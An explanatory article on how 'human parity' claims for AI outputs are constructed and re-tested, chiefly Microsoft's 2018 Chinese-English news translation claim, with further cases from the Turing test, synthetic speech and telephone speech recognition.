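# Human parity claims for AI outputs: how they are constructed and how they fail

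## What a human parity claim says and what it is made of

A human parity claim states that an AI system's outputs match human outputs on a named task, by a named test. The outputs may be translations, poems, songs, recorded speech, chat messages or examination answers. The best-known example is *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which announced that a Microsoft system had reached the level of professional translators on news text. Every such claim comes from a designed comparison. Some people supply the human work, other people usually judge it against the machine's, and a statistical rule applied to their answers determines whether the two count as matching.

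Readers outside the field rarely see that design. Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, observed that researchers mention the limits of their results in the body of a paper, but that these limits are missing from the titles and then from the headlines. TechRadar, for example, reported that Microsoft's AI now translated Chinese as well as a human translator. A customer who believes this has a reason to stop paying translators, and Poibeau described translators' fear of losing their jobs or seeing the price of their work fall. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, themselves drew the link to jobs. In their test, an interrogator chats with a person and a program at once and must say which is the person. They took it to measure whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party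 noticing, which bears on fraud as much as on employment.

Policy depends on human comparisons too. A safety assessor learns little from a model's score on virology questions without knowing how trained biologists do on the same questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore asks AI developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use.

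Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with humans altogether. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that tests of autonomous superhuman performance implicitly make replacing people the goal, and they would test teams of humans and AI systems instead. A recent policy article in *Science* also objects to asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre. These arguments concern whether parity is worth pursuing, which is a separate question from whether a given parity claim is true.

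### Three claims under one word

Researchers use "parity" for at least three different things. Sometimes they mean that judges cannot tell machine work from human work. Jones and Bergen tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they told to play a young, introverted person who uses slang. After five minutes of chat, judges picked it as the human in 73% of games.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so something in its messages did differ from the human messages, and they misread the difference. If they had perceived no difference, they would have picked it about half the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time, which looks more like a real tie. But that figure pools undergraduates, who chose the model 45% of the time, with paid online participants, who chose it 65% of the time.

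Parity can also mean that judges rate the machine's work as highly as human work, whether or not they can tell which is which, as in Microsoft's translation claim. Or it can mean that the machine scores as well as people on a task graded against an answer key rather than by judges' impressions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines claims of this last kind. The best systems had by then beaten the recorded human score on six of the ten language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE.

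An invented case shows how much these can differ. A local newspaper is considering a program that writes short summaries of town council meetings, and the editor compares three versions of it with the paper's own reporters. Some readers see one summary by the program and one by a reporter, and say which one a person wrote. Other readers score each summary from 0 to 100. The council clerk checks how many of the ten main decisions each summary reports correctly.

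| Version of the program | Readers who correctly pick out the reporter's summary | Readers' average score (program / reporters) | Decisions reported correctly (program / reporters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 90% | 70 / 70 | 9 / 9 |
| Chatty | 50% | 70 / 70 | 6 / 9 |
| Plain | 50% | 55 / 70 | 9 / 9 |

Readers recognize the polished version as machine-written because no reporter writes so evenly, but they like it just as much as the reporter's summary, and its facts are right. The chatty version passes for a reporter's work and readers like it, but it gets four decisions wrong, which readers can't tell because they weren't at the meeting. The plain version is accurate but dull. Half the readers attribute the dullness to a machine and half to a tired reporter, but they agree that they would rather read the reporter's summary. Each version fails a different one of the three parity claims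 and meets the other two.

In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched answers from real users of an online platform. They found the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. They made both judgements on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. Similarly, *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), a study of Japanese haiku, found that readers' impressions of a poem predicted whether they believed a person had written it much better than they predicted whether that belief was correct. So when judges do no better than guessing at whether a person or a machine made something, as *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports for faces, poems and paintings, we cannot infer that they think the machine's work is as good.

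### Six choices behind a verdict

If the editor now wants to test properly whether the polished version is as good as the reporters' work, she has to make six choices: the task, the human comparator, the items, the judges, the question with its context, and the decision rule.

The task needs a more precise definition than "summarise the meeting". The editor settles on 200 words, written from the transcript, for ordinary sessions but not budget night. The program's instructions are also part of the task. When Jones and Bergen removed the persona from their instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. Their result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt.

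The editor must next choose the people whose work the machine has to match. The newspaper could use senior reporters, trainees or freelancers paid by the piece, and it could give them an hour or ten minutes. The editor chooses senior reporters and allows them an hour. Published human scores often have a weaker basis. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, Declerck and colleagues report that the human score comes from crowd workers who answered 100 random questions per task, with a majority vote of five workers deciding each answer. The systems answered the full test set. In the yes/no task BoolQ, those 100 questions made up about 3% of it. Readers often cannot check how a human score was obtained. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human score or other human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people taking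 part.

For the items, the editor draws 100 past meetings at random and takes one summary of each from a reporter and one from the program, so both summarize the same easy and difficult meetings. Using the program's best of five attempts would measure something different, unless the reporters also got five attempts.

The judges will be 100 subscribers, each of whom reads the two summaries of one meeting. Whether their opinions are worth anything depends partly on agreement between judges, so a second group of 100 subscribers reads the same pairs. Raw agreement flatters judges, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. The usual correction is a coefficient called kappa:

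κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of cases in which the judges agree and P(E) is the share in which they would agree by chance. If the two groups agree on 60 of the 100 pairs and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-tested the Microsoft system in *Attaining the Unattainable?* and measured a kappa of 0.254 between two professional translators and 0.130 among three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications. Low agreement matters especially for parity claims, because judges who choose more or less at random will make any two things look equal.

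Then the editor has to word the question. "Which summary is better?" leads readers to judge style, whereas they can't answer "Which is more accurate?" without the transcript. The editor asks the first question and withholds the transcript, so the test can support a claim about what readers like but not about accuracy. The editor also removes the bylines to blind the judges, who then don't know who or what produced each summary and can't let their opinion of AI sway their verdict. In a double-blind test, the people who deal with the judges don't know either. Hassan and colleagues used the term for a somewhat different safeguard, in which the colleague who ran their evaluation had no part in building the systems and the builders never saw the human translations. Blinding also requires random placement, or readers may learn that the reporter's summary is always on the left. Läubli, Castilho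 and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, shuffled both the order of the items and the side on which each translation appeared. They also included a few translations with scrambled words to catch judges who were not reading.

The last component is the decision rule, which sets how far a result must be from chance to count as a difference. Suppose 58 of the first 100 subscribers prefer the reporter's summary and 42 prefer the program's. The chance level, meaning the score that pure guessing would give, is 50% when there are two options and no ties, and 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if subscribers had no preference. For 58 against 42 it is about 0.13. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant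 when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which with 100 judgements takes a split of at least 61 to 39, so the editor finds no significant difference. People often misread a p-value of 0.13 as a 13% probability that the two summaries are equal.

How much weight the finding deserves depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If 58% of all subscribers prefer the reporters, a test with 100 meetings and 100 readers would reach significance only about three times in ten, and one with 400 of each almost nine times in ten. The proper way to support a claim of parity is an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

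Interrogators who guess at random would also produce a 50% split, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games. This shows that they were attentive enough to catch a crude program, but not whether they would have caught a subtle difference.

### The two definitions of 2018

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity in two ways. Under the intuitive definition, a machine has achieved parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human's. Under the statistical definition, it has achieved parity if people's scores for its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from their scores for the corresponding human translations.

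Microsoft's team adopted the statistical definition. The intuitive one does not specify which bilingual person should judge, how many sentences that person must read, or what happens when two judges disagree. If one assumes that people can score single sentences, one can average the scores over many sentences and judges and compare the averages with a standard statistical test. The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's annual competition, already collected scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and grouped systems by significance at the 0.05 level. Microsoft's team kept that procedure, using bilingual crowd workers who scored how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning of the source. The result is a yes or no answer that other laboratories can check on the same data, as several soon did.

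The intuitive definition requires a judge to find the two translations equal, but the statistical definition requires only that a test fail to find a difference, which happens easily when the test has little power. Hassan and colleagues caution that parity in their sense does not mean that the machine outperforms people or makes no errors, and that it does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages.

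The definition spread to other fields despite this weakness. In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) adopted it almost word for word for synthetic speech. They tested an earlier system called VITS against recordings of a human speaker, using 50 utterances and 20 judges for each. When judges rated each recording by itself from 1 to 5, VITS averaged 4.49 and the human speaker 4.52, with a p-value of 0.24, so VITS had reached human level under the definition. When judges compared the two versions side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, VITS came out 0.19 points worse, with a p-value of about 0.0003, and no longer met the definition. Tan and colleagues concluded that separate ratings are too insensitive, and they added rules requiring more than 20 native speakers as judges, at least 50 utterances, side-by-side comparison, and an average difference close to zero. The 2018 definition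 sets none of these rules, so whoever runs the test can choose the judges, the number of items and the form of the question.

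## Chinese to English news translation in 2018: one claim and its re-tests

On March 14, 2018, Microsoft announced that its researchers believed they had built the first system able to translate sentences of Chinese news into English as well as a person. Xuedong Huang, who led the company's speech and translation work, said everyone in the field had dreamed of this. His colleague Ming Zhou cautioned that the team had yet to test the system on news as it came in. Another colleague, Arul Menezes, said the team had chosen a best case, with two languages that have plenty of training data and general news in fairly common vocabulary.

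Later systems have overtaken this one, so the case is weak evidence of how well machines translate today. It is still the best documented parity claim, because Hassan and colleagues released their translations and all the judges' scores. Three other groups then had new judges assess the same translations, and each group changed the test in a different way.

### The test that Microsoft ran

The sentences came from newstest2017, the test set of the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation, which contains 169 news articles and 2,001 Chinese sentences. The conference supplied an English translation, but Hassan and colleagues knew that it contained errors, so they ordered two more from a translation vendor. The vendor's translators produced one from scratch, with instructions not to use online translation engines, and the other by correcting the output of Google Translate, a method known as post-editing.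 The translation from scratch served as the human reference for the parity claim.

The machine translation came from a system named Combo-6. Nine separately trained neural networks each produced eight English versions of a Chinese sentence, and another program picked one of the 72. Like most systems at the time, Combo-6 translated each sentence without using the ones before and after it.

The bilingual crowd workers who judged the translations also worked one sentence at a time. They saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. The sentences came in random order, so no judge could follow a news story from beginning to end. Fifteen judges took part in each round, and three of them scored each translation. Hassan and colleagues occasionally showed the judges a deliberately spoiled translation and excluded anyone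 who failed to notice it. Because some judges score higher than others, they also measured each score against that judge's own average.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 69.0 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate corrected by humans | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system of the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human, supplied by the conference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translator, October 2017 | 56.0 |
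| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so the result met the 2018 statistical definition of parity. The fifth row is the human translation that came with the test set, and Combo-6 scored significantly higher. If Microsoft's team had used that translation as the human benchmark, they could have claimed that their system was better than humans.

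These averages pool three of the six rounds of judging that Hassan and colleagues ran. Those three used the same sample of sentences and almost the same judges. The other three rounds each used a fresh sample, and the human reference averaged higher than Combo-6 in all of them, by 68.6 to 67.9, 67.4 to 65.3 and 66.6 to 65.2. None of these leads was significant by itself, but Combo-6 came out ahead only on the sample behind the headline result. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because adjusted scores from different samples are hard to combine, since a judge's personal average depends on which sentences that judge has seen.

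### Chinese that had begun as English

To save money, the conference used the same sentence pairs to test translation into English and into Chinese. About half of the Chinese sentences in newstest2017 were therefore translations of English news, which systems then translated back into English. Linguists call the language of translated texts translationese. It tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than what people write in their own language. For instance, a translator may use one word throughout where the author used several synonyms. This should make translated text easier for a machine to translate.

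Toral and colleagues tested whether this had affected the result. They took 49 of the articles, containing 503 sentences, 299 of them originally written in Chinese. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology read the sentences in their original order, each with the Chinese sentence before and after it. For each sentence, they ranked three English versions shown side by side (the human reference, Combo-6 and Google Translate), with ties allowed. The team converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors from the results of their matches against each other.

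The human reference scored significantly higher than Combo-6 on sentences originally written in Chinese (1.94 to 1.20). Combo-6 scored higher on sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English (1.06 to 0.77), but that difference was not significant. As expected, the original Chinese also used a wider range of words than the translated Chinese. Its ratio of different words to total words was 13% higher in samples of equal length.

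The same pattern turned up in Microsoft's own data. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, split the scores behind the headline result by the origin of the source text:

| Origin of the Chinese text | Human reference | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Translated from English | 70.0 | 73.8 |

So the tie came from averaging a human lead on the first half with a machine lead on the second. The human reference scored 2.9 points higher on the second half than on the first, while Combo-6 scored 9.5 points higher.

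Whether the human lead on original Chinese is statistically significant in these data depends on the analysis. In the later conference version of the work, *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) report that the machine's lead on translated text was significant but the human lead on original text was not. Toral and colleagues modelled the individual scores from all of Microsoft's rounds and estimated the human lead on original Chinese at about five points out of a hundred. The p-value was 0.06 in their first model and below 0.05 in a second model fitted only to the sentences originally written in Chinese.

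Some text in the test set went from English to Chinese and back, such as the headline "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The conference's Chinese translation was clumsy, and its grammar implied that the loft was doing the makeover. Microsoft's human translator, who saw only the Chinese, wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Combo-6 produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional judges ranked it above the human version. Their ranking was right, but translating a clumsy Chinese version of a good English headline back into English is a poor test of translating Chinese news.

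The effect also appears in other languages. Zhang and Toral, in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, examined three years of the conference's news task, covering 17 translation directions, and found that translated source texts inflate the scores people give machines. Graham and colleagues found higher scores on such texts for almost every system entered in 2017 and 2018. The average gain ranged from 1.65 points (Russian to English) to 18.04 points (English to Latvian). This does limited harm when researchers compare machines with each other, because their scores rise together and their order mostly stays the same. But it distorts comparisons between machines and people, because human translators gain much less from simple source text, as the Chinese data show. The conference stopped using translated source texts in 2019.

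However, translationese cannot be the whole explanation. When Toral and colleagues analyzed both halves of their sample together, as Microsoft had done, their judges still ranked the human reference significantly higher, by 1.59 to 1.23. Their test also differed from Microsoft's in who the judges were, and it let them see some context and compare translations directly.

### Professional translators and bilingual researchers

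On the original Chinese sentences, the gap between human and machine translation was much wider in the two professional translators' rankings than in the three researchers' rankings. The human reference scored 2.25 and Combo-6 scored 1.20 based on the professionals' rankings. The scores based on the researchers' rankings were 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant, so those rankings alone would have confirmed Microsoft's finding.

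Toral and colleagues attribute this to leniency. People without translation experience overlook subtle faults, or notice them and don't mind, so they judge good and mediocre translations to be closer in quality. In an earlier project they cite, which covered 11 languages, crowd workers also scored machine output higher than professional translators did, and corrected very little of it. The higher agreement between the professionals fits this explanation, but the kappa values of 0.254 for professionals and 0.130 for researchers cover only the first 18 articles, because one researcher stopped there. Over all 49 articles, the professionals reached 0.265 and the two remaining researchers 0.196, a smaller gap than the one usually quoted.

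With only two professionals and three researchers, it is also hard to separate the effect of profession from the habits of individuals. The groups differed in native language too, since all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English and may have been quicker to notice unnatural English.

### Single sentences and whole articles

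Professional judges did not always prefer the human translation. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) recruited professional translators through ProZ, an online marketplace for freelancers. The judges averaged almost 14 years of experience and received about $189 each. All the texts were originally written in Chinese, so translationese was not a factor. Each judge compared the human reference with Combo-6, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles.

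Four of the judges assessed adequacy by reading the Chinese text and choosing the translation that better kept its meaning. Another four assessed fluency by choosing the translation that read better in English, without seeing the Chinese. Both groups could also call a tie.

| What the judges assessed | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
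| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The first row reproduces Microsoft's tie, with experienced translators and text originally written in Chinese. The machine had a lead in that row, but it was not statistically significant. The second row shows a statistically significant preference for the human translation.

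Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In one test article, about a cultural festival in Hong Kong, Combo-6 translated the festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second, while the human translator used one name throughout. Someone who reads only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has no reason to suspect that the name is wrong. In another article, the human translator consistently used "WeChat Move the Car" for the name of an app, while Combo-6 used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. Combo-6 also used "his family" for the family of the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, who is a woman. A system that translates each sentence separately will make such mistakes, and many of them will be missed if the test also presents sentences separately.

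The sentence-level adequacy figures, 49.5% and 41.4%, come from only two people. There were four adequacy judges, but two had accidentally been given single sentences from articles they also read in full, so Läubli and colleagues discarded their sentence judgements. The first two rows of the table therefore compare two judges with four. The discarded judgements had favoured the human translation by 98 choices to 76, perhaps because those judges remembered the articles. With all four judges included, the sentence result would have been almost exactly even.

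Still, context seems to affect the same judges' preferences. The two judges whose sentence judgements remained preferred the machine translation by 103 to 86 when rating single sentences, but the human translation by 49 to 36 when rating whole articles.

Läubli and colleagues were surprised that the fluency judges, who saw only the English, significantly preferred the human version even in single sentences, because researchers at the time regarded fluency as the main strength of neural translation. Microsoft's judges had scored only accuracy, so they did not assess fluency, on which Combo-6 did worst. Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine translation follows the source text closely and that native speakers of Chinese, who made up most of the adequacy judges, may find such literal English more acceptable than others do. If so, the native language of Toral's three researchers may partly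 explain their leniency.

### The quality of the human translations

Matching a human translation means little if the human translation is bad. Toral and colleagues had native speakers of English and Chinese review Microsoft's human translations of the texts originally written in English. They found wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, omissions and mistranslations, and suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had only edited machine output.

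Microsoft's data are evidence against the second suspicion, at least for Google Translate. Hassan and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between translations with BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 that counts shared words and short phrases. Google's output scored 47.0 against the translation people had made by correcting it, but only 17.7 against the one made from scratch.

To find out how much the choice of human translation matters, Läubli and colleagues ordered another one from a different vendor for their 2020 article. A native English speaker revised it heavily to make it read well, and new professional judges then compared it with Combo-6.

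The judges preferred the new human translation to the machine's for fluency, 61% to 18% in whole articles. They showed no significant preference for adequacy, with 50% for the human and 41% for the machine in whole articles, and 46.6% against 34.6% in single sentences. When judges compared the two human translations with each other in whole articles, they favored Microsoft's over the new one for adequacy, 64% to 27%. The reviser had apparently made the new translation smoother but less faithful to the content.

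Läubli and colleagues conclude that heavy editing can make a human translation indistinguishable from a machine's in accuracy. This conclusion is too strong, because the human version was ahead in both comparisons and a test with so few judgements could easily miss a real difference. They had rightly been wary of the same inference when Microsoft drew it. Their experiment does establish that two professional translations of the same articles can differ clearly in adequacy, so a machine's result depends on which one it is compared with.

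A count of errors shows where the three translations differed. A co-author bilingual in Chinese and English read 150 sentences in all three translations, in the context of their articles and without being told which translation was which.

| Sentences out of 150 with at least one error of this kind | Microsoft's human translation | Heavily edited human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
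| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Error visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error, including rarer kinds | 81 | 103 | 118 |

Combo-6 had errors in significantly more sentences than Microsoft's human translation, especially incorrect words and faulty word order. The heavily edited translation had few word-order errors but often left words out, which changed the meaning of 62 sentences, compared with 34 for Combo-6. For example, it drops "recently" from a sentence about how managers of the Chinese retailer Suning had recently been meeting people from Apple.

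Counts like these depend heavily on who does the counting. Hassan and colleagues had checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences for almost the same kinds of error, and found incorrect words in 7.6% of them and missing words in 5.5%. Even if no sentence had more than one kind of error, their figures would add up to only about 26% of sentences with any error, while Läubli's co-author found errors in 79%. Part of the gap may come from the texts, since Microsoft drew its sample from the whole test set, including the easier half. But a threefold difference suggests that the two teams defined errors very differently. The comparison between columns is more reliable than the totals, because the same person applied the same standard to all three. It could still be biased, because that person was a co-author of the article, and someone who knows machine translation well can often recognize it without a label.

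### The re-run with more sentences

Graham and colleagues criticized both the parity claim and its re-tests. Hassan and colleagues had reported at least 1,827 assessments per system for their headline result. After removing the quality checks, Graham and colleagues counted 1,629 ratings of Combo-6. These covered only 181 distinct translations, each rated about nine times, and only 92 of them were translations of text originally written in Chinese. Repeated ratings give a good idea of how people judge a particular translation, but they provide no information about sentences that nobody rated.

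They complained mainly that the re-tests used only a handful of judges, who agreed poorly with each other. The kappa values in the 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, for instance, ran from 0.13 to 0.32. Both re-tests also relied on ranking, which the Conference on Machine Translation had dropped, partly because judges who ranked translations agreed so little. TrueSkill, which Toral and colleagues used to process their rankings, was designed to order systems from as few judgements as possible and is not a standard significance test. Neither group had worked out in advance how many items it needed to detect a difference of a given size.

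Low agreement and small samples would be strong objections if the re-tests had found a tie, but they found a human advantage despite both. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low agreement, because Läubli's judges missed only 6 of the 168 translations with scrambled words. They probably read carefully but disagreed about what makes a translation better, since nobody had told them how to weigh one kind of error against another. The small number of judges is a more serious problem, because four or five people may share a taste that other readers don't have.

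Graham and colleagues therefore ran the comparison again on a larger scale. They kept Microsoft's 0-to-100 scoring and hired crowd workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used only articles originally written in Chinese and showed the sentences in their original order. They collected 13,214 assessments from 131 workers and threw out half because the workers had failed the quality checks.

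| Translation | Average score | Distinct translations rated |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 80.3 | 902 |
| Google Translate corrected by humans | 76.6 | 904 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 |

The human reference was significantly better than both of the others. This is the strongest evidence against Microsoft's claim, because it does not depend on the opinions of a few translators or on the switch to ranking. It also qualifies the earlier finding about expertise, since crowd workers can tell these human translations from the machine's when they score enough sentences originally written in Chinese and see them in their proper order. However, Graham and colleagues changed several things at once and can't say which change made the difference.

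The other result in the table is a tie between Combo-6 and the corrected Google translation. Graham and colleagues accept the tie as genuine because the sample is so large, which means that Combo-6 alone had reached the level of an older system with a human editor.

The workers also scored whole articles. The three translations ranked in the same order, scoring 78.9, 77.5 and 76.0, but with only about 110 articles for each, the differences were not significant. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the test's low statistical power and do not claim parity, although someone looking at these figures alone could have claimed it again.

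### The claims of 2019

Microsoft's claim had a parallel at the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation, where CUNI-Transformer, an English to Czech system, scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organisers warned against reading this as parity. In 2019 they changed the test to use only source texts in their original language and to let judges see sentences in the order of the article. Läubli and colleagues report that under these rules the human Czech translation was significantly better than the same system's, and that its lead was larger when judges scored whole documents.

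The stricter test nevertheless produced new claims. A Facebook system appeared to translate better than humans from English to German, and as well as them from English to Russian and from German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) examined all three claims. The conference had still relied on crowd workers and machine translation researchers, who could not look ahead to later sentences. Toral recruited 14 judges, eight of them translators, and gave them the neighbouring sentences on the screen and the full source article in a separate file. They ranked human and machine translations of just over 300 sentences in each direction.

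The parity claim for English to Russian translation failed. Translators preferred the human version in 42.3% of cases and the machine version in 34.4%. The other judges also preferred the human version, by 45.5% to 35.8%. Both differences were significant.

German to English was more complicated because there were two human translations. The conference had given judges one of them as a reference, so that people who didn't know German could take part, and the judges had scored both the other human translation and the machine's output against it. The machine's wording was much closer to the reference than the second human translation's was, with a BLEU score of 35.9 against 21.9. A judge who treats the reference as the standard may mark down a good translation because it is phrased differently.

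Toral stopped using the reference translation as the standard and had judges compare all three translations with the German source. His two translators rated the machine translation level with the reference and clearly below the second human translation, which they also preferred to the reference. So the conference had used the weaker human translation as its standard and may have penalised the better one for departing from it. The only judge in this direction who was not a translator, however, preferred the machine translation to the better human one by 66% to 19%.

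From English to German, the results did not support the claim that the system was better than humans, but they were consistent with parity. Translators chose the human version in 36.9% of cases and the machine's in 34.9%. The other judges preferred the machine, by 42.3% to 36.7%. Neither difference was significant. Toral accepted this as parity under the 2018 definition, based on five judges and 302 sentences. Because of what he had seen in the two translations from German, he also suspected that the human translation into German could have been better.

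## Which humans the machine is compared with

Toral suspected that a better human translation into German would have beaten the machine's. The same doubt applies to any parity claim, because people who do the same job differ in skill, and most do better work with more time or a colleague to check it. A claim of parity with "humans" is about particular people working under particular conditions, so another team can sometimes overturn it by hiring different people.

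### Telephone speech, 2016 and 2017

This happened to Microsoft in speech recognition before its translation claim. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested a system on a standard set of recorded American telephone calls. In the Switchboard half of the set, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome half, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, which makes them harder to follow. The measure was the word error rate:

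WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the transcriber replaced with a wrong one, D the number left out, I the number wrongly added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript.

To find the human error rate, Microsoft's team slipped the calls into the regular workload of professionals who already transcribed speech for the company. As usual, one person transcribed each call and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The system's was 5.8% and 11.0%, and Microsoft announced parity.

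IBM's researchers doubted the human figures. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had the language-data company Appen transcribe the same calls. Three people each transcribed every call independently, listening several times, and a fourth checked their work.

| Who or what transcribed the calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
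|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals, with correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Appen's transcriber 1, alone / checked | 6.1% / 5.6% | 8.7% / 7.8% |
| Appen's transcriber 2, alone / checked | 5.3% / 5.1% | 6.9% / 6.8% |
| Appen's transcriber 3, alone / checked | 5.7% / 5.2% | 8.0% / 7.6% |

Saon and colleagues took the best checked result, 5.1% and 6.8%, as human performance, and concluded that neither company had reached it. For CallHome, this conclusion holds with any of the three transcribers, since even the weakest, working alone, made far fewer errors than either system. For Switchboard, it depends on which human score is used. IBM's system, at 5.5%, beat the transcribers' average when they worked alone (5.7%) but not their average after checking (5.3%). Picking the best of three people after seeing their scores also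 slightly overstates human performance, because part of a best score is luck.

Microsoft's human figure is still useful to a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service, because it measures how many errors such a service makes on an ordinary working day. But the paper's title claimed human parity, and careful transcribers turned out to make about a third fewer errors on family calls than Microsoft's professionals had.

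Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half of the test appear in the data used to train such systems, which gives the machines an advantage. In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1%, which matched IBM's human figure, but this was on the Switchboard half.

### Translators with and without machine help

In translation, the human comparator has recently become harder to define because many professionals now start from machine output. For its 2026 competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) encouraged the people who wrote its human references to post-edit machine translations. It also planned to have no human reference for many language pairs.

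Judges at the 2026 conference marked the errors in each text and then scored it from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the released scores for 16 language pairs, only six of which had a human translation. Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Post-edited translations came second when every document counted equally, but eighth when every item counted equally, behind six of the competing systems.

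The two averages differ so much because a spoken document was a single item, while a document of software text contained up to 37 items. Counting by document therefore gives far more weight to speech. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own system, PseudoRef, which picks the most promising of up to 26 machine translations of each document. It trailed the post-edited human translations by 19.5 points on speech and by 2.2 points on everything else.

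These rankings are weak evidence that machine help makes translators worse, because the two kinds of human translation mostly covered different languages, with different judges, and ESA scores from different languages are not comparable. Comparing each kind with PseudoRef on the items they share is safer. Translations from scratch lead PseudoRef by 5.7 points and post-edited ones by 5.8, so there is little sign of a difference, although PseudoRef may be better in some languages than in others.

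*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used an AI model to mark the errors in every entry. Two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, included both a post-edited human translation and one written from scratch. In both pairs, the model ranked the post-edited version first and the version from scratch fifteenth. A system in fifth place would therefore be below human level if compared with the post-edited version, but well above it if compared with the version from scratch. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may reward polish, or may be more tolerant of translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited ones tend to.

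### The references of 2024 and 2025

Human references were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024 and for 6 of 15 in 2025. The two years are hard to compare, though, because the languages changed and because in 2025 the organisers deliberately picked difficult news articles, social media threads and video transcripts, which are also harder for human translators.

According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional agencies produced the reference translations, all following the same written brief. A different partner sponsored each language pair, so several agencies took part, and the organisers accept that this may have made quality uneven. They also caution that the translations were not necessarily edited as much as a sworn translation or a published novel would be.

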